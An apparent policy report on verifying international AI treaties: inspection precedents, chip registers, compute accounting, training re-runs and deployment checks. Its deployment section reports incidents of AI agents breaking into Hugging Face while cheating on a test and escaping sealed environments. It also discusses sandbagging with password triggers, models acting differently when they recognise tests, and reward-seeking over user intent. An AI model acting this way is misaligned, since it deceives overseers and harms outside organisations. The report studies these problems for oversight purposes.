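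Andersson Sundén and colleagues see the pattern as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty an inspectorate, because two parties can inspect each other but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. In the same figures, however, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms rely on the parties themselves, so having many members has not usually forced states to create an inspectorate or borrow one.

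Institutional bodies run only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but Chennery and colleagues found that they run 9 of the 13 that provide for challenge inspections. They conclude that an inspector's institutional credibility matters most when the visit is adversarial. This is plausible, since a state may find an unwelcome visit easier to accept from a neutral team. But the dataset records only what treaties allow, and no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

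A sample like this can show which arrangements states have been willing to sign. It is much weaker evidence about what would work for AI, for several reasons:

- It contains only treaties that states concluded. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A failed attempt to create an inspectorate leaves no mechanism to count.
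- Many of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow. The 95 per cent may reflect how two nuclear superpowers behaved, more than any general effect of having two parties.
- Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent choices. Negotiators who had accepted reciprocal inspection for missile bases were likely to accept it for factories too, so 99 mechanisms amount to far fewer than 99 separate decisions.

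Wan and colleagues scored the treaties from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. They conclude that multilateral negotiations produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The Iran deal fits this conclusion poorly, since it had seven state parties and scored 48.8. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that verification is weaker when many states are subject to inspection, because inspectors checked only Iran.

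### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and its verification system is simple. Any of the 29 members with full voting rights, called Consultative Parties, may send observers to any station at any time without warning. They may also inspect ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points and fly over any area. The treaty has a small secretariat in Buenos Aires, but NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* points out that it has no body to oversee compliance.

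States carried out a little over 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015, about one a year. Each usually covered several sites, which is presumably why *The utility of inspections* gives a total of 386. Twenty-three countries have taken part, including Brazil, Peru and South Africa.

Although the right itself is free, using it is expensive. One Australian team travelled 10,000 kilometres to inspect six stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. Poorer states have mostly dealt with this by sharing inspections. In 2005 Britain invited Australia and Peru to join an inspection of the Antarctic Peninsula, and the team travelled on a Royal Navy icebreaker. Peru had to supply an inspector but no ship, and its inspector saw 14 working stations, including Russian, Chinese and British ones.

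The poorest members can't inspect at all, because only Consultative Parties have that right. To become one, a state must show "substantial research activity" in Antarctica, usually by building a station, as *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016) explains. An AI agreement that reserved inspection for countries with advanced AI industries would similarly exclude most of its members.

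States have accepted open access on this scale partly because research stations hold few military secrets. Each state also decides for itself where to inspect and what to do about the results. *The utility of inspections* recommends a formal schedule, compulsory follow-up and an independent inspectorate, which suggests that reciprocal inspection leaves gaps even in Antarctica.

### Conventional forces in Europe

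The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, it had 30 members, or 435 pairs of states. The negotiators kept the number of inspections manageable by setting a quota for each host rather than for each pair. Once the initial reductions were over, a state had to accept routine inspections each year equal to 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", roughly the units and depots that held the limited weapons. A state with 100 such objects had to accept 15 inspections a year, whether it had two treaty partners or 29. No single country could claim more than half of a host's quota.

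This makes the number of visits depend mainly on the number of sites rather than the number of pairs of states. If the world had 200 large data centres and each host accepted visits to 15 per cent of its sites a year, inspectors would make 30 visits a year, however many states had signed.

The states then had to decide who would use the visits. NATO members coordinated through a committee so that two allies didn't use their visits on the same base, and they concentrated on the former Warsaw Pact. Smaller countries could put officers on an ally's team. A country outside any alliance had no such help claiming its share of the visits.

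Russia stopped taking part in December 2007. The other members went on inspecting each other, and NATO countries went on giving Russia their data until 2011. In that respect, a reciprocal system with many members proved sturdier than New START, where one party's refusal ended both inspections and data exchange. But the countries still inspecting each other were much less worried about one another than about Russia. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response.

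### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's whole territory at 72 hours' notice. It also limits how many flights each member must accept a year. The limit was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus jointly, and two for Portugal. By 2020 members had made more than 1,500 flights.

The treaty helped smaller states in ways that an AI agreement could copy. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg counted as one party for quotas. Ten NATO countries shared a set of cameras in a pod that fitted under a transport plane, so they didn't each have to equip an aircraft. Any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight, so a country with no satellites could get the same evidence as the country that flew the mission. The treaty limited how sharp the images could be, so members knew in advance how much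 they were revealing.

The weakness of the Open Skies Treaty was that its members allocated flights by consensus. In 2018 a dispute between Russia and Georgia blocked the allocation and grounded almost all of that year's flights, including those over uninvolved countries. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The remaining members can still fly over each other, but they have lost access to the United States and Russia, the two countries with the most to photograph.

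### Hosts, users and members without inspectors

Developing countries could have several roles in an AI agreement, and one country may have more than one. Some will host foreign-owned data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company and serve a Chinese developer.

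Inspecting such a site would need cooperation from the host government, which has the legal power to let inspectors in, the owner, which has the records of the chips, and the customer, which knows what the chips were computing. If the agreement made only the host responsible for declaring the site, a government with few specialists would be vouching for facts it could not check. Trade records already show how much a host government can miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

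The INF Treaty is not a very encouraging precedent for host countries. Soviet inspectors could visit American missile sites in five West European countries, which had agreed with Washington to let them in but gained no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union. A country that hosts American or Chinese data centres could likewise receive a great power's inspectors with no right to send its own.

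Other countries will mostly use AI rather than train it. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a country can be exposed to a dangerous model even if it has no large data centre to declare. It needs reliable findings about tests done elsewhere. Under reciprocal verification, it would have to send its own experts, if it had any, or trust somebody else's. Under an inspectorate, it would receive the same reports as every other member and have a vote, though the inspectors might include none of its nationals.

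### What smaller states could do

Relying on a great power is the cheapest option. A small state could let American or Chinese inspectors check its data centres and accept the inspecting government's word about everyone else's. There is a civilian precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. But a state that relies on one great power has no independent grounds for doubting that power's findings, and the other great power may not accept them.

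Pooling gives small states evidence of their own. The shared cameras and the borrowed icebreaker show that it can work, at least between countries that already trust each other. But those countries were sharing equipment and transport, whereas inspecting a data centre would depend more on scarce experts. Countries that have no such experts can't gain any by pooling with each other. A standing regional inspectorate would be a more ambitious form of pooling, and it could train and keep these experts.

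Lighter duties would suit countries with little compute. An AI agreement could copy the IAEA's small quantities protocol and exempt any country with fewer than, say, 1,000 advanced chips from most checks, since it could not realistically break a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. But a country might keep its exemption while it builds more capacity. Saudi Arabia was still under the old version of the IAEA protocol while it was building its first research reactor, and agreed to give it up only in 2024. Computing capacity can grow even faster. Huawei's site at Horinger went from cleared land to a running building in about 20 months. A light protocol for AI should therefore end when a country starts building a large data centre, and inspectors should keep the right to visit before then. The protocol would not suit a Gulf state with large foreign-owned sites, because developers could move their training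 there to avoid inspection.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose another option, jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify states instead of inspecting every company. Each government would license its own developers and data centres, and the organisation would check that the government's rules and enforcement met a common standard. In one version, governments would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. The operators of those data centres would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers training frontier models.

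The penalty for losing certification would be commercial. Certified states would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. A state might have to write these bans into its own law to get its certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it, whereas the usual difficulty is getting them to punish anyone.

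The proposal works well for countries without inspectors. A government could ask the organisation's staff to monitor its companies directly, and would only have to punish any violations the staff found. This would cost less than setting up a national agency, and other states would be more likely to believe the results. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison by Hans Blix, who doubted that people would trust a lift if the sign said the owner of the house had inspected it.

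But Blix's point counts against the rest of the scheme, because the United States and China would still inspect their own companies. Trager and colleagues chose this deliberately because they think international inspectors inside the leading firms would probably spread those firms' secrets, and they want national regulators to act as a firewall. That may be enough when the danger is a careless company, but not when the suspect is the government itself. A secret state project would never apply for a licence, so an auditor could find the licensing office in perfect order. The proposal also excludes military and intelligence systems.

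Trager and colleagues draw their evidence from other industries. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, found 76 per cent of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as a result. They also point out that under international standards, fatal aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite vastly more passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of that decline.

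Trade bans would put the most pressure on countries that need to import chips and sell abroad, including most developing countries and the Gulf states. They would put much less on the United States, because governments that cut it off would lose access to most of the world's AI compute. Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version of the scheme might unravel if a few key markets left.

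## Checking AI training

A rival's officials, an international inspectorate and a national regulator would all find it difficult to verify a compute ceiling, because they would have to find out how a state's chips have been used. Any ceiling depends on a register of large data centres, which would be easier to check because it covers only where the chips are.

### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more, ten times the ceiling in the earlier examples. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

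10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 320,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and supporting equipment, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts. A state willing to wait a year could manage with 80,000 chips and about 110 megawatts.

Satellites would probably find a single site of either size. But the state could divide the ninety-day run among 64 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 7 megawatts, and satellites often miss sites that small. Training across distant sites is less efficient because the links between buildings carry much less data than the cables inside one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this penalty will almost disappear. If it does, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

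Other states can only estimate the number of chips from outside a data center and must go inside for a reliable count. To learn what the chips computed, they need sensors, the operator's records or the code.

### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) proposes concentrating on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory. Owners would report to a register whenever they sold or moved a chip, and inspectors would visit random samples to confirm that the chips were at their registered locations.

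Chips already in use are harder to track because companies sold millions of them before anyone kept a central record. A million untraced chips would be enough for three forbidden training runs at once.

At a declared site, inspectors would count chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras. They could watch the exits, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. According to the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart wrote their paper, such inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. They are also the least controversial method among specialists. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements, and seven included on-site inspectors.

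Inspectors from rival governments are well suited to counting chips on site. The work takes little judgement, it need not expose any code, and each government would believe its own count. An international inspectorate is better suited to checking supply-chain records. A chip may pass through Taiwan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates before it is used, so no single government holds all the records, and an inspectorate could reconcile them in one register.

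A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. An inspectorate could run the servers for every member, though the United States and China might each want their own.

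### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know how many chips a state has, they can ask whether its declared work explains what the chips did. Specialists call this compute accounting:

unexplained time = total chip-days − chip-days used by verified work

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. The state passes if the unexplained chip-days are too few for a forbidden run, which takes about 29 million at the speed assumed above.

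The more chips a state has, the more precise the accounts must be. The Epoch AI and Stanford figures given earlier imply that the United States has the equivalent of about 12.3 million H100 chips, which supply some 4.5 billion chip-days a year, and that China has about 1.7 million, which supply about 620 million. A forbidden run would take up 0.6 per cent of the American total and almost 5 per cent of the Chinese one. The two countries would therefore not get equally good evidence about each other under the same ceiling, because Chinese inspectors would have to explain more than 99 per cent of American chip time, while American inspectors would have to explain only about 95 per cent of China's.

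These percentages describe the worst case, in which any of a country's chips could join the same run. Inspectors could relax them by showing that some chips can't take part.

One way to prevent chips from being used for training is to limit the connections between them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, the adjustments each calculates for the model's weights. Chips that answer users' questions in text send much less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code, so even a rival's inspectors might be acceptable. But the limits would obstruct legitimate services that handle images or video, and they could become useless if methods of distributed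 training improve.

Another approach is to measure the chips from outside, with power meters and other sensors, but power use is only a rough guide to computation. Baker and colleagues report that chips may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their rated speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have organised it. Chips also repeat some calculations because this can be more efficient than storing the results. A developer could therefore honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest developer could use the same explanation to hide other work. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurement suits agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. It could not provide the precision that the American total requires.

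Sensors might be better at detecting the *kind* of work. Training and answering questions tend to produce different patterns of power use, though an operator could disguise one as the other with some loss of speed. Scher and Thiergart propose making the disguise harder by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record the power pattern of an approved task while confirming what was running, then leave, and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

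Researchers have begun to study this problem with real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia's H200 chips during training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. Some of the recordings include training hidden inside declared inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the wider task of identifying work from its physical traces. Researchers are right to test hidden training, but a government with billions to spend could try many more ways to hide it than a laboratory can.

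The sensors reveal fairly little, so a rival could read them. The temporary access to code is much more sensitive, so an inspectorate whose staff had no duty to report to a rival would be better for that step.

### Re-running a sample

Accounting for chip time works only if developers did the work they declared. Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. They would also keep the code, data and settings. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result closely matches the later one.

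Suppose a developer has falsified 60 segments of a run, a segment being the training between two checkpoints. If inspectors re-run 5 per cent of all segments, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This depends on three assumptions:

- Inspectors choose segments at random, after the developer has handed over a record that it can no longer change.
- Re-running a false segment always exposes it.
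- An honest segment never fails the test.

If re-running exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent. If the developer had falsified only ten segments, the chance would be 40 per cent even with a perfect test. Honest segments could also fail, because chips introduce small random differences and no repeat is exact. If one honest segment in a thousand failed and inspectors re-ran 500, they would find at least one apparent violation in about 39 per cent of honest runs. A treaty would need a procedure for repeating a failed test before anyone made an accusation.

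Even a small sample takes a lot of computing. Five per cent of a run just under the ceiling is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would occupy 16,000 chips for ninety days.

A more serious weakness is that a developer might pass the test with a false record of the run. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as making the developer start from random weights and use its data in a random order that it can't choose. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random order is also impossible when the model generates training data during the run, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A false record may differ from a true one in very few places, so Baker and colleagues want low-compute tests on every segment as well as full reruns of a sample.

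Work in 2026 has not closed these gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists replaying training segments as a method that needs research and development. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that produces a signed record of a training job. The signature lets an outsider check whether anyone has altered the record since the system wrote it, but a rival government would also have to trust the system itself. So far the system handles small tasks with tables and images, and its designers did not build it for treaties.

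Re-running training exposes almost everything a developer wants to protect, including the weights. A host would probably accept staff from an inspectorate for this work more readily than staff from a rival, but the rival would want proof that the inspectorate staff's computers had not been rigged.

### Devices on network links and inside chips

Inspectors could collect their own record instead of relying on the developer's. A network tap copies data as it passes between chips or servers, so inspectors can later compare the copy with the declared work.

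Baker and colleagues put the traffic at a link between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep only random samples. The links between individual chips carry about ten times as much and reveal more, but tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware. Operators would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. Even with perfect copies of the traffic, nobody yet has a complete method for proving that the chips did only what the developer declared.

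*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic for later checking. The device is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. The design is schematic and does not address whether the declared work complies with the rules.

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. Many already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. Inspectors would then have the clearest view of what a chip did, because they would not have to infer it from outside.

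However, a state that physically controls a chip has many chances to tamper with it, and existing chips are poorly protected against this. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technology. They also calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the roughly 20 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

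A cheaper option is to put a small, secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record the chip's activity or block forbidden work. A device that can block work gives power to whoever controls it. If a large American training run needed China's approval, China could stop the run by not replying. Some proposals would require several parties to sign before any large run begins, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* no prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. This power would be safer with an inspectorate than with a rival, provided that no single member could direct the inspectorate. For devices that only record, the choice between an inspectorate and a rival matters less than who can read the recordings.

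### What the staff know

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Three are technical: features inside chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running. The other three rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence.

Large training projects employ many people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A treaty could require companies to send all relevant employees to regular private meetings at an office that the inspecting side controls. Since everyone would go, the company could not tell who had reported something. Such meetings need little new technology. However, a government might confine a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, which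 would be easier if AI systems did more of the engineering.

An inspectorate has a clear advantage in conducting interviews. An American engineer who talks privately to Chinese officials about a secret project looks like a spy, even if the treaty allows it, and a Chinese engineer who talks to American officials is in at least as much danger. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could reduce the problem by hiring citizens of other countries as interviewers.

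### Equipment that both sides have to trust

The host of a data centre worries that a rival's sensor could steal model weights or sabotage the chips, while the inspecting side worries that a sensor supplied by the host could report false readings.

Baker and colleagues recommend that the two sides agree on one simple, public design for the devices, use it in both countries and watch each other manufacture them. The host could scan every device and take apart a random sample. The inspecting side could seal the devices and check the seals on later visits. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder to send out stolen data or issue commands to many devices at once.

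Random checks protect the inspecting side better than the host. A developer hiding a large training run would probably have to falsify many readings, so a modest sample would catch at least one. But a spy might need only one doctored device, and a host that dismantled 5 per cent of the devices would miss it 95 per cent of the time. The host would therefore have to rely mainly on scanning the devices and controlling what leaves the building.

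Both sides must also be able to trust the computers that analyse the evidence. Re-running a segment of training requires the model's weights and code, so Baker and colleagues describe a secured cluster. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that the results are genuine. To prevent leaks, the host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out only a small amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Inspectors might never handle the weights.

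A fixed program could run the tests, but its designers would have to foresee every problem. Human auditors could follow up an odd result, but they would remember what they saw and might have to live in isolation while they worked. AI auditors could also follow up odd results and then have their memory wiped, but both sides would have to trust the AI.

Nationality still matters under this arrangement. American officials would be reluctant to put an American company's weights on Chinese machines, even in a room they guarded well, and Chinese officials could suspect a hidden flaw in any chip designed in the United States. An inspectorate could own the cluster and choose staff from other countries, which would make the staff easier to trust. But it would still have to buy chips from outside suppliers, so the question of whether the hardware was safe would remain.

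### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates, first published in November 2024, of how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare:

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising work by its power and network patterns, with temporary code access | High | Under 2 years |
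| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running sampled segments | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about the technical methods. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade all three technical layers until research is much further along. The methods that rely on staff are closer to being ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

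Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run confidential tests.

Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues require a system that protects even military and intelligence uses of AI, while Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, including to code. Given the disputes over access in every earlier treaty, Harack and colleagues' stricter assumption seems more realistic for the United States and China, unless a crisis changes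 what the two countries will tolerate.

Without the technology, an agreement could still require AI chips to be switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have operators do this whenever inspectors could not get enough assurance about how the chips were being used. Inspectors or approved devices would then confirm that the chips stayed off. Almost any inspector can check this, but a shutdown would stop useful work along with forbidden training, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

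It is doubtful whether the five years of serious effort have begun. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors like those described above, and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. The devices and tests published in 2026 are mostly designs and early experiments.

### Why chips are harder to limit than missiles

Unlike a missile, an AI chip has more than one purpose. A state can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model, so inspectors can confirm that it owns 100,000 chips and still not know whether it is keeping the agreement. Inspectors who watched a missile being destroyed knew that nobody could use it again, but those checking AI training have to keep checking for as long as the ceiling lasts.

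Manufacturers could narrow the problem by making chips that run models but can't train them efficiently. Companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. A treaty would need chips designed to prevent this.

Training also becomes more efficient every year, whereas a missile's range stays the same. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years, or about 40,000 chips running for ninety days. The parties could lower the ceiling to match, but inspectors would then have to account for chip time eight times as precisely. The world would also have more chips by then, making the accounting harder still.

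Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that a compute limit can hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip manufacturing, at considerable economic cost. The case for a compute limit is strongest if the limit is temporary, so the years needed to prepare inspections are a serious problem.

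## Checking AI deployment

Even if inspectors accounted for every chip-day of training, they would know little about how a country was using its finished models. They would need to know this to verify a ban on deploying models that fail agreed safety tests.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The forbidden training run described above needs about 320,000 chips for ninety days, but a single server with eight H100 chips has enough memory to run the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run it in an ordinary office, or in another country. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to deployment on that scale. A government could do much of its hacking or weapons research with far fewer chips.

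Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about checking models that run in weapons than about checking those in data centres. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort.

Developers also keep changing a model after they release it. They retrain it, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, or connect it to new tools. A model that could only write text may be able to break into a network once it can run programs, even though its weights are the same. The parties would have to agree on which changes require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could submit a weak version and upgrade it afterward without another test.

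### Use before release

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies, before any release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

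Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wanted deeper access for itself, but the order of events supports its argument. Apollo also warns that a model with harmful aims could run unauthorised copies of itself inside a company or tamper with its successor's training.

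A ban that defined deployment as public release would not cover any of this. The parties could instead count a model as deployed once staff let it act outside a sealed test. Inspectors would then need to be inside the company for months, because a visit before each launch would come too late. The United States and China might use their planned incident channel to report a break-in, but only after it had happened.

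To check the ban, an inspector would have to confirm that the model in use is the one the testers examined, that it passed their tests, and that its safeguards are on.

### Is it the same model?

The simplest way to check whether two models are identical is to compare their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. Testers could record the hash of the weights they examined and compare it with the hash of the weights in use. But the host's own computers would calculate the second hash, and a dishonest host could make them report the approved model's hash while running another model.

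*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden. The chip could certify that the weights and code in use are the same as those tested. Nvidia already offers a version of this. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic forms of the method to be available soon, though the weak security of existing chips is also a problem for this method.

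Inspectors could rely less on the chips by keeping a random sample of requests and answers, and rerunning the requests on the tested model in a secured cluster. If a developer secretly used another model for 1 per cent of requests, a sample of 300 would include at least one of its answers about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Telling the two models apart is harder, because the same model can answer the same request in slightly different ways. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, which, like their other technical methods, need more research.

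Both methods cover only the copies of a model that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and to monitor it closely. This doesn't help once a developer has published the weights, so testing would have to come before publication.

### Did it pass?

The secured cluster could also run the safety tests. Harack and colleagues recommend making the infrastructure transparent to both sides while keeping the content of the tests secret. The host could then check that the equipment could not be used to steal its model, but could not train the model on the test questions.

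The equipment may be ready before the tests are. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages, and they warn that many important properties may be impossible to verify even with secure chips and the right model.

A failed safety test is usually better evidence than a passed one. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, it has the ability. If it gives poor instructions, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, or the model may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A government that wanted to cheat could train a model to do this, for example by making it answer weapons questions wrongly unless the request contained a password.

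A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody trained it to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint research with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The two organisations also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate these faults in its own models.

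A dangerous model may pass its tests even if it sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model attacks computers without permission in 10 per cent of the runs it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, testers will see attacks in 0.5 per cent of their runs (0.10 × 0.05). The model would pass under a rule that allowed attacks in up to 1 per cent of test runs.

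Testers can make their tests more realistic, check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, or study records of its ordinary work. These records are the best evidence, because there is no test to recognise, but they contain many of the developer's secrets.

### Are the safeguards on?

Developers release some models that have dangerous abilities, but add safeguards. They train the models to refuse certain requests and run separate programs that block forbidden questions and answers. An agreement might let such a model pass only with these safeguards in place.

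Inspectors could test a public AI service by opening accounts under false names and sending it forbidden requests. They could do this today, but would learn only how the service treats ordinary customers. A developer could still switch off the safeguards for its own staff or for the army. In principle, secure chips could also certify that the programs that block forbidden requests were running, but this method would have the weaknesses already described. Anyone who downloads a published model can remove its safeguards, so testers would have to judge it as if it had none.

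Outsiders have to work with the developer to check safeguards on internal use. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, recently helped OpenAI stress-test the systems that monitor its models for misbehaviour. The two have provisionally agreed to do so again, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who can look inside in 2026

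Some governments already test models through national institutes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. The institutes depend on developers' consent, and the White House showed in September that it could also delay British access. An international network of institutes, founded in November 2024 by nine countries and the European Union, compares testing methods and runs joint exercises. China was not a founding member, and the network has no right to see anyone's models.

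AI companies have recently promised private evaluators deeper access. In September Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord commits its signatories to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

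The terms for Anthropic's evaluators in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms for OpenAI's evaluators come from Mowshowitz and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Who checks | What they may see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|
| National institutes | Models that developers agree to share | Their own governments |
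| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | The public, after redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons risks | The public, if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | The public, after redactions |
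| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests of its models' behaviour | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Auditors under the accord | The company's controls and monitoring | A committee of the company's board |

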